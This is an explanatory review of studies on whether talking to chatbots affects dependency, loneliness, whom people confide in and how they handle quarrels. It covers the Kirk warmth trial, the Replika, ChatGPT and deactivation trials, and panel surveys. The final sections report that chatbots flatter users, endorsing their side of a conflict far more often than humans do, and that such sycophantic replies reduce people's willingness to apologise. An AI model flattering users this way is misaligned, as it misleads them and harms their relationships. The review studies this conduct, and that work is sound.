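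Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05), and the estimated effect on social health was +0.04 (−0.02 to +0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average differences between warm and cold versions over a month of short conversations.

The topic of conversation did make a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. No individual would notice a difference that small, and the interval (from −0.11 to −0.01) comes close to zero.

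The emotional group may not have got worse. After a month, its members were doing about as well as people in the single-conversation trial, while the political group was 0.09 standard deviations better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed out on the benefit of more useful ones. That is plausible, but people willing to sign up for a month of daily sessions may also differ from those who sign up for a single conversation. The confidence interval reported for the 0.09 estimate, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on it, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

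### From four profiles to one person in 23

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. To find them, the researchers estimated two trends for each participant, one for how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot over 20 sessions and one for their sadness over four Fridays. They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
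|---|---|---|---|
| Growing engagement | Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Signs of dependency | Down | Up | 23.0% |
| Losing interest | Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Healthy satiation | Up | Down | 13.8% |

The 23.0% counted as showing signs of dependency includes anyone whose wanting rose and liking fell, even very slightly, because the sorting used only the direction of each trend. Some people would also fall into this group by chance. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would show both. The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together, as they normally do.

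The better evidence comes from comparing the randomised groups. Warm versions raised the odds of the dependency profile by a factor of 1.28 compared with cold ones. This factor is called an odds ratio, and it is hard to picture, so the researchers converted it into a number needed to harm. That is the number of people who must be exposed for one more person to be affected, or 1 divided by the difference in risk. The calculation can be checked by hand, using a base rate of about 21% for the cold versions, which fits the overall figure of 23%:

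1. A risk of 21% means odds of 0.21 / 0.79, or 0.266.
2. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340.
3. Odds of 0.340 mean a risk of 0.340 / 1.340, or 25.4%.
4. The risk has risen by 4.4 percentage points, and 1 / 0.044 is about 23.

For every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more shows the dependency profile. The increase is the same for people who discuss emotional topics instead of political ones. People who had both a warm version and emotional topics had 1.70 times the odds of showing the profile compared with people who had a cold version and political topics. Their risk was about 27% instead of 18%, or one more person in every 11.

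The figure of 23 depends heavily on the base rate. If a stricter definition of dependency applied to only 2% of people, the same odds ratio of 1.28 would mean one more case in about 180. The figure is also uncertain. The researchers tested only for an increase, and their result (p = 0.025) corresponds to an ordinary 95% interval that just reaches no effect. Based on that interval, the true number could be as low as 11, or warmth might make no difference. The evidence for the combined exposure is firmer, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 40.

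"Harm" is a strong word for what the trial counted, because someone could have the dependency profile without having lost sleep, neglected a friend, or tried and failed to stop using the chatbot.

### Is sadness at an ending a symptom?

The case that wanting grows rests heavily on the Friday statement about sadness, but missing something is different from craving it. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* says researchers often measure wanting by how hard people will work for a reward, or by asking how much they want it right now. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people wished they could talk to the chatbot between sessions, which is closer to wanting. They combined this with a question about acting on its advice. Warmth raised the combined score by only 2.7 points, and they didn't use that score to sort people into profiles.

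Timing is a further problem, because most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant a weekend's break, but on the fourth it meant the end. People on a four-week pottery course might report a similar jump in sadness at the last class without being dependent on pottery. The last week's answers also affect the profiles, because each person's trend in wanting rests on only four answers. The ending doesn't explain why warm versions produced more sadness than cold ones, since both groups faced it.

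De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, treats distress at separation as one of four ordinary signs of attachment, along with staying close to the companion, turning to it for comfort and drawing confidence from it for the rest of life. On this view, attachment can be good for people, and designers should worry about features that make it insecure or exploit it. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) sets a stricter test. A bond counts as attachment only if it also lasts, matters to the person and leads them to seek contact, so sadness at separation would not be enough to show attachment, let alone addiction.

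People's behaviour when they are free to stop would be stronger evidence. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks on either Replika or word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 Replika users (22%) said they had continued using it at some point, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62%). Wordle is unusually popular, and a group this small could easily miss the few people who become strongly attached. Still, the result counts against the idea that a few weeks with a companion app make most people want more of it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues could not measure whether people would keep using the chatbot, because it became unavailable when the trial ended.

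The trial recorded only what people said they were likely to do, but summaries of it sometimes go further. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen says that people "actually sought more AI companionship" while enjoying it less.

### Would it happen with today's chatbots?

The trial ran from April to June 2025 and used a model that was already much smaller than the leading ones. A model that was better at conversation might stay interesting for longer, which would slow the fall in liking. It might also create stronger attachment, or make the warmest style feel less false and so move the peak of the curve. We can't tell from the trial which of these would happen.

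Participants were also assigned the conversations and paid to have them. An ordinary user who gets bored can stop, but these participants could miss only one session a week. Some of the fall in liking may therefore reflect boredom with an assigned task, though boredom alone wouldn't explain why the cold versions became more engaging. On the other hand, five to ten minutes each weekday is a mild exposure compared with hours of talk at night by someone who is lonely or distressed. The trial sampled the general population, so it provides little evidence about such users.

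As of the end of 2026, no other team appears to have repeated the experiment or published a detailed critique of it. The most similar study is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a three-week trial of flattering chatbots. Its participants became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. The steering vector in the Kirk trial raised sycophancy along with warmth, so a repeat would be most useful if it varied the two separately, let people keep access to the chatbot afterwards and recorded who came back to it.

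## Does regular use leave people less lonely or more?

In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on users' social health, but everyone in that comparison was talking to a chatbot. To find out whether regular use makes people more or less lonely, researchers also need a comparison group of people who don't use a chatbot or who continue their usual habits.

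Comparing users with non-users is not enough to answer this question, because the two groups differ from the start. In a French survey by the research centre CRÉDOC, 40% of people who used AI for emotional or social conversation said they always or often felt alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. Among people who reported four or five of the complaints the survey asked about (insomnia, back pain, headaches, nervousness and depression), 17% used AI in this way, compared with 6% of people who reported none. Chatbots are unlikely to cause back pain, so part of the gap in loneliness probably reflects who chooses to use them. The link between use and loneliness looks weaker among people who already use companion apps. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low),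 the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors.

### Assigning people a chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano measured loneliness in their comparison of Replika with word games. Of the 183 people who began, 155 finished the 21 days, and they completed their ten-minute sessions on an average of 6.6 days a week. Replika users did not differ significantly from word-game players on 20-item loneliness and 18-item social health questionnaires. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

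Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than people who played word games, both after one week (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks (1.94 versus 1.49). The difference had disappeared by day 21. Perhaps chatting reminded users of what they lacked or made them more eager to see people.

The trial also shows why researchers shouldn't simply ask users whether a chatbot has helped. People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to report that it had improved their relationships with family and friends, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But how humanlike they found it was not significantly related to their scores on the social health questionnaire.

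In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 students in their first semester at university. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a supportive chatbot, another texted a fellow student picked at random, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, students who texted a fellow student were less lonely at the end than at the start. Those who texted the chatbot ended up as lonely as those who kept a journal. Texting the chatbot improved students' mood straight afterwards, but these improvements didn't add up to a lasting one.

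Over two weeks, texting with a stranger eased loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, which qualifies the finding by De Freitas and colleagues that 15 minutes with either relieved loneliness about equally. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people become less lonely partly by caring for someone else, which a chatbot gives them no chance to do. That is plausible, but the trial didn't separate it from the simpler explanation that a fellow student can become a friend. Students paired with a person were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended.

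The largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked, while a control group carried on as usual. People assigned to the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the treatment group also spent less time with friends and family. The treatment group nevertheless rated their conversations with AI as more pleasant than the control group did.

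*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers' analysis plan, sets out opposing predictions for how people would feel and for their social lives, without favouring either outcome. Daily conversations might help people put worries into words and get useful feedback, or might keep them brooding on their problems. People who felt calmer might see more of their friends, or a convenient machine might replace some of that contact. The results fit the pessimistic prediction in both cases. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong rumination, leaving someone "slightly less inclined to go out".

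The abstract describes the effects as "consistently adverse" but doesn't give their size, so it doesn't show how much lonelier people became. A trial this large can detect effects too small for any individual to notice. Fréget and colleagues planned for 10,000 participants, expected a fifth to drop out, and calculated that they could then detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A clear result in this trial therefore doesn't contradict the lack of one in Guingrich and Graziano's.

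Dropout could distort even a randomised comparison if the conversations led some people to leave. The researchers planned to check for this with a method called Lee bounds. Suppose each group starts with 5,000 people, and 4,250 people in the control group but only 4,000 in the chatbot group answer the final survey. The researchers would remove the 250 loneliest controls and recalculate the effect. They would then do the same with the 250 least lonely controls removed instead. If the chatbot group is lonelier both times, uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the result. In a pilot with 1,000 people, dropout was unrelated to the assigned group.

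A harder problem is that people in the treatment group had to think and talk about their own lives every day for a month, while the control group did not. Some of the harm may come from dwelling on personal matters daily, regardless of who or what is listening. Adding a group that wrote about the same matters in a diary would have tested this. The trial still shows that advising ordinary adults to talk to AI about personal matters every day leaves them, on average, slightly or considerably worse off than if they had been left alone.

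### Heavy use that people chose for themselves

The other large trial compared ways of using a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). These assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

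A version of the paper dated March 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, did report small differences. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. But the researchers had adjusted these figures for the time each person spent chatting, and the voices led people to chat for longer, at 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, compared with 4.4 by text. This adjustment matches a voice user with a text user who chats for just as long. At six minutes a day, that means comparing an ordinary voice user with an unusually keen text user, and the keenness might explain any difference in their loneliness.

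Loneliness and socialising also both fell slightly over the month across the groups. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The result that has drawn most attention is that people who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, after allowing for their scores at the start. Average daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28, and the pattern appeared in every version of the task.

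Participants chose to spend those extra minutes, however, so confounding is possible. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT longer and also finish the month lonely, and adjusting for his initial loneliness score would not correct for that. To learn whether the extra time did any harm, researchers would have to assign it, for instance by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for 30.

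### Taking the assistant away

Researchers can also start with regular users and remove the chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. About 81% of those in the two-week group who answered the final survey had kept to the ban.

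Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also met more people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more supported (0.10). Their working hours did not change detectably. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement and about as many noticed little or no change. Nearly 8% said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for example by asking a relative for a recipe.

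These effects are small, and Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, points out that the researchers had sized the study to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations. A study of that size will usually miss a true effect of 0.10, and when it does detect one, it often overestimates it. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the two-week group answering the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who stood to earn much less for keeping to the ban ($5.71 rather than $80). Zhao and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and got similar estimates. Participants also knew they had given up ChatGPT, and some may have expected to feel better without it. But if expectation or the money had simply cheered them up, their general mood should have improved too, and it did not change detectably.

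The study provides little evidence about empathetic conversation, because productivity was the main use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants and only 3.2% of their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Its results suggest that an assistant can reduce contact with people just by answering questions that users would otherwise have asked a colleague or relative. The effect was larger among people who had held an account for longer, but it did not vary with minutes of use per day. We would expect this if long-standing users have more changed habits to undo, although people who signed up early may also differ from those who came later.

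### Following people for a year

Panel studies can follow people for much longer than these trials, and they can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first.

The usual method is a cross-lagged panel model, which estimates two equations at once:

isolation now = a × isolation last time + b × chatbot use last time

chatbot use now = c × chatbot use last time + d × isolation last time

a and c reflect how stable loneliness and chatbot use are over time. If d is above zero, people who were lonelier at one survey use chatbots more at the next than others with the same earlier use. If b is above zero, people who used chatbots more at one survey are lonelier at the next than others who were equally lonely before. Both can be above zero, in which case loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other.

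In this simple form, the model can confuse lasting differences between people with changes within them. A shy man may be lonelier than average and use chatbots more than average at every survey, without either causing the other. Questionnaires measure earlier loneliness imperfectly, so adjusting for it doesn't fully remove his shyness from the comparison, and the remainder can inflate b. Many researchers therefore compare each person with their own average. Suppose Ruth answers four surveys:

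| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Survey 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of chatbot use a month | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Isolation (1 to 7) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Her use and her isolation both average 4. Her use is above average at surveys 2 and 3, and her isolation is above average at surveys 3 and 4, so isolation follows use by one survey. The reverse pattern doesn't appear, because her use rose after a survey at which she felt less isolated than usual. Four surveys of one person can't establish which comes first, but the same pattern across thousands of people would suggest that use does.

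Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots for social purposes in each survey, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. These purposes included advice on life decisions as well as companionship. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey used chatbots more four months later, and greater use predicted more isolation four months after that.

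The second result depended on the measure. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question about how isolated people had felt from others. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore firmer than the evidence for the reverse. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they had not specified them in advance.

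Confounding can still make such a model's results misleading, even about the order of events. If Ruth's sister emigrated between the first two surveys, Ruth might start talking to a chatbot within days but grow isolated only over the following months, producing the same pattern as in the table. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, relocations, new relationships and becoming a parent, which covers some of these cases, but no list of life events will include everything that can make a person lonely.

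Surveys four months apart would also largely miss an effect that appears within a week and fades within a month. Each survey asked about the past four months as a whole, so the researchers can't tell whether the use or the isolation came first within that period. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, which adds to the uncertainty.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. It measured general well-being, which is broader than loneliness. Intensive use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. It did predict intensive use a year later, which was associated with less time among people and lower well-being. This indirect link is the basis for the claim in the paper's subtitle that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being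 through lower human interaction".

But the last three links in the chain (later use, time with people and well-being) all come from the same survey. The figures fit equally well whether people talk to Character.AI all evening, see fewer friends and become unhappy, or become unhappy first, stop seeing friends and then fill their evenings with Character.AI. The estimated effect along the chain is also tiny. Someone one standard deviation above average in initial intensity of use would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later because of continued use. That estimate is uncertain because nearly two-thirds of the original participants are missing.

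Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Hu measured how supported students felt by chatbots, not how much they used them. A student who talks to a chatbot every night may still feel little support from it. Lonely students may also find it harder to feel supported by anyone or anything. The study can therefore help show whether feeling supported goes with being less lonely, but it cannot settle whether using a chatbot more often would help.

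### Chatbots built as treatment

Results look better when a chatbot is designed to treat a condition its users have. The best-known example is Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built on a language model and trained on therapeutic conversations. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues gave it for four weeks to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms after four weeks had fallen by about 6.1 points on a 27-point scale for Therabot users and 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. The advantage remained at eight weeks, when the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points.

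These effects are far larger than any in the studies of loneliness, but the trial addressed a different question. Therabot's users began with serious symptoms and had a lot of room to improve. The chatbot also used techniques from therapy to work towards a goal, whereas a companion app may only make conversation. And a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it receive nothing and know that help is coming later. The trial doesn't show how Therabot compares with a self-help book or a weekly call from a volunteer.

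In 2024, Zhong, Luo and Zhang pooled 18 randomised trials of earlier chatbots, with 3,477 participants, and found more modest benefits. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. Three months after treatment, the researchers could no longer detect a benefit for either, possibly because the effects had faded or because too few trials had followed people for long enough. Either way, relief at the end of treatment doesn't show a lasting change in how people handle their feelings.

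*Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes research in which using Replika reduced loneliness among severely lonely Chinese college students after one, three and five months. This suggests that a companion app might work as a treatment for severe loneliness, but it conflicts with the results from Li's first-semester students and from the French adults. One possible reason is that a chatbot helps most when someone has almost no company for it to replace. However, people selected for being unusually lonely tend to become less lonely anyway as bad periods pass, so the reliability of the result depends on how similar the students who used Replika were to those who did not.

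### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants and length | What they did | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 21 days | Chatted to Replika for at least 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Li and colleagues | 296 new students, 2 weeks | Texted a supportive chatbot daily | Texting a random student; a one-sentence journal | As lonely as with the journal; only texting a student helped |
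| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, 28 days | Had a personal conversation with AI daily | Carrying on as usual | Lonelier, with more dinners alone |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 28 days | Talked to ChatGPT for at least 5 minutes a day | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference between groups; people who chose to talk longer ended up lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | Gave up AI assistants | Giving them up for one day | Less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations |
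| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 adults, 12 months | Lived as usual | Users at different levels | More use predicted more emotional isolation, but no significant loss of social connection |

None of these studies found that regularly talking to a chatbot made people less lonely than they would otherwise have been. Together, they suggest that the average effect is between zero and a small harm, at least for people who aren't severely lonely to begin with. Their results differ within that range, and much of the difference comes from how the studies were designed.

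The comparison group matters most. Li's chatbot would have looked ineffective in a trial that compared it only with the journal, and harmful in one that compared it only with the human partner. Without a comparison group, almost any result is possible, whatever the chatbot's effect. Osmonbekov mentions a programme in New York that gave an AI chatbot to nearly 1,000 older adults and reported a decline in loneliness. But an older person who joins a programme may also receive a visit to set up the device, calls from staff and a reason to talk to the grandchildren about it, any of which could reduce loneliness. Fang's participants also became slightly less lonely over their month, and the researchers rightly declined to credit the chatbot.

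Assigning people a chatbot removes the problem of selection, but the resulting use is mild and a little artificial, typically five or ten minutes of conversation a day by people who might never have sought it. Studies of voluntary use include people who talk for hours, but the heaviest users are also likely to be those with the most reason to be lonely. Fang's trial contains both kinds of evidence, so it can report no effect of assignment alongside worse outcomes for heavy users. Zhao's approach avoids part of this trade-off by starting with people who already have the habit and randomising who gives it up. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind with devoted users of companion apps, who might miss their chatbot more, or gain more from a break.

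The chatbots and conversations also differed. Li's chatbot played an ideal friend, and the French participants used whatever tool they liked but had to discuss personal matters. Zhao's participants mostly used ChatGPT for work and errands. They became less lonely without AI, while the French participants became lonelier with more of it. These results are compatible but may have different causes. Asking an assistant about a recipe could replace a call to a relative without encouraging brooding, whereas talking to it every night about a quarrel could replace the call and encourage brooding too.

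Some studies seem to conflict only because they measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt just before and just after a session, and found that they felt less lonely afterwards. Folk and Dunn asked about the previous four months. Suppose Ruth's loneliness falls by six points out of 100 whenever she talks to her chatbot and returns by morning, while her usual level rises by one point a month because she rings her sister less. A researcher who questions her before and after each session will record a benefit every time, even though her usual level will be six points higher after six months. Dunn makes a similar point in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, comparing chatbots to crisps, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else but are a poor substitute for meals.

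"Loneliness" covers several things that don't always change together. The French trial used a three-item scale that asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer scores from 1 to 3, so changing one answer from "hardly ever" to "some of the time" adds a point to a total between 3 and 9. The researchers also counted lunches and dinners alone and meetings with friends or relatives. These counts measure isolation, whether or not people mind it, but not the loneliness people can feel in company. Dunn argues that a person's general sense of connection is more stable than passing feelings of isolation, so we should expect chatbot use to affect those feelings first. If so, a trial lasting a few weeks could find no change on a broad questionnaire even though people already felt more cut off. Researchers would need to repeat the surveys over a longer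 period to see whether the broader measure eventually changed too.

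## Does using a chatbot change whom people turn to and how they treat others?

Loneliness scores don't measure whom people confide in or how they behave in a quarrel. After a year with a chatbot, someone might feel no lonelier than before but have stopped phoning her sister or apologising to her partner. Researchers have looked for both kinds of change, but mostly by asking people what they would prefer or intend to do, and rarely by recording what they did.

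### How a work tool becomes a confidant

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang, Maes and Goldenberg argue that people seldom set out to confide in a machine. Their argument has three steps:

1. Emotional support arises by accident. Someone asks ChatGPT to help draft an apology, mentions feeling guilty about the fight, and gets sympathy along with the draft.
2. The sympathy is better than the user expected, which raises their opinion of the chatbot as a source of support.
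3. The next time something goes wrong, the user is more likely to choose the chatbot and less likely to choose a person.

Shi and her co-authors call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones. It also happens between people. If a colleague responds warmly when we confide in them, we are likely to confide in them again. The researchers expect the effect to be stronger with a chatbot because a colleague is sometimes busy, tired or asleep.

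Their evidence for the first step is an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had started by using a chatbot for ordinary tasks. Someone who drafts emails with ChatGPT and never confides in it has no reason to join such a community, so the analysis shows that people can drift into confiding in a chatbot, but not how often this happens.

The survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues gives a better idea of the drift, though only within a companion app. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots after about a year, the share who described theirs at least partly as a companion rose from 52% to 66%. People who used the app more heavily at the start also disclosed more a year later, even after adjusting for their initial disclosure. However, another 108 people had stopped using the app. People who disclosed more at the start also did not go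 on to use it more intensively, though we would expect them to if confiding drew people back.

An older chatbot seems to have had the opposite effect. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study in which 118 people talked to the chatbot Mitsuku for three weeks. Over time, participants liked it less and shared less with it. The second step of the argument holds only if the chatbot exceeds expectations, which today's models do more easily.

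### What 28 days of conversation changed

The main evidence for the third step comes from the 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, which assigned people to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed a question from the first and last surveys about whom participants would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* reports that preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6% among people assigned personal topics. The underlying figures show that these are percentage points:

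| Assigned topic | Chose a human, day 1 to day 28 | Change in points | Chose a chatbot, day 1 to day 28 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% to 72.3% | −10.3 | 31.6% to 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Open-ended | 80.5% to 75.1% | −5.4 | 24.9% to 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Non-personal | 83.1% to 81.6% | −1.5 | 20.2% to 19.0% | −1.2 |

In relative terms, the share choosing a human fell by about 12% in the personal group, and the share choosing a chatbot rose by about 37%. Answers barely changed in the non-personal group, which served as a control, so getting used to ChatGPT doesn't alone explain the shift. In the open-ended group, the rise in preference for AI was statistically significant, but the fall in preference for humans could be due to chance. Only about 10% of that group's conversations involved emotional support, so the rise is some evidence that a little incidental support is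 enough to change people's preferences.

Participants could tick several answers, so choosing a chatbot did not mean rejecting people. At the end of the month, far more people in the personal group still chose a human than a chatbot. The fall in the share choosing a human also included people who switched from "human" to "no preference".

The personal group started out 11 percentage points keener on chatbots than the non-personal group. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between groups of over 300 people. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, but the gap suggests the groups differed in other ways too. Uneven dropout is one possible cause, since the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. If people who disliked discussing their lives with a chatbot dropped out, those who remained would be unusually receptive to it.

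The researchers also analysed the conversations. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, and people who received more empathetic replies were less likely to choose a human. This part of the analysis was not randomised, so the replies may not have caused these choices. Someone who talks more about their troubles will receive more sympathy, and may already have been moving towards AI.

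### Five minutes with a stranger

Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other and told them which it was.

After the conversation, 70.1% of the people who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time, up from 67.7% who had chosen it beforehand. Among those who had talked to a person, the share choosing AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. The paper presents the difference between the groups afterwards as evidence that an experience of either partner makes people more likely to choose it again, but most of the change was in the group that talked to a person. This suggests that talking to a person drew people towards human company more than talking to AI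 drew them away from it, though the comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly between the two surveys.

The likely reason is that people had expected strangers to be judgemental. After five minutes with one, they rated the stranger 1.2 points less judgemental than expected on a seven-point scale. This gives some support to the idea of path dependence, because someone who confides only in a chatbot never discovers that people are less judgemental than they feared. It also suggests that the habit is easy to break, at least early on.

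The experiments support the second step of the argument more directly. People's opinion of AI's emotional support rose by about one point after they had talked to it, even if they had wanted to talk to a human. But they rated the AI conversation clearly better than a human one only if they had chosen AI. The AI's replies were equally empathetic in both cases, according to an automated analysis, so the difference in ratings seems to come from what people wanted.

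### Do people act on the preference?

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preferences, not behaviour. Someone who says on a survey that they would vent to a chatbot may still ring their sister instead. The same trial gives some reason to doubt that stated preferences carry over into behaviour, because the assigned topic changed whom participants said they would choose but had no detectable effect on how much time they spent with other people.

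Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern in their three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots. People who used one had a smaller gap between how inclined they were to ask close friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the AI. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users did not spend less time with others, but time together is a crude measure of how much people confide. Ruth could still have lunch with her sister every Sunday but no longer mention the quarrels.

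Zhao and colleagues' study of a break from AI assistants is the best evidence of a change in behaviour. People who gave up AI had extra social contact, which grew over the two weeks, and 19% of them described seeking out more interaction, such as by staying longer in conversations. But most had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the study provides little evidence about confiding.

The same trial shows why self-reported changes need checking. Two weeks after the break, people who had gone without AI for longer reported less AI use than the comparison group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no reliable difference. Some people may have cut down on other assistants, which those records don't cover, or overestimated how much they had changed.

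No published study appears to have recorded whom people told about their troubles before and after months of using a chatbot. The month-long trial is good evidence that personal conversations make people more willing to confide in AI, but much weaker evidence that people stop confiding in one another.

### What a flattering reply does to a quarrel

A chatbot that takes a user's side in an argument can also affect how the user treats the other person. Suppose Ruth has shouted at her partner for coming home late and half suspects she overreacted. If the chatbot tells her she was right to stand up for herself, she may not apologise.

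In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots give replies like this. When people asked for general advice, human respondents endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and 11 AI models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The models also endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans, must also be in percentage points, because the human baseline on the Reddit posts is zero, and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, and newer ones may behave differently.

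The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see what such replies do. In each, some participants received sycophantic replies that endorsed their side of a conflict, and others received replies that disapproved of what they had done. Participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair matters by apologising, taking the initiative or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how the sycophantic group differed from the other group on scales from 1 to 7, with the relative change in brackets:

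| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a conflict and read a reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined a conflict and read a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Discussed a real conflict from their own life in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effect was smallest in the live chats, which most resemble ordinary use. People know more about their own quarrels than about an imagined one, and have probably partly made up their minds already. Even so, a single eight-turn conversation changed participants' willingness to repair the relationship by half a point. The sycophantic model in those chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

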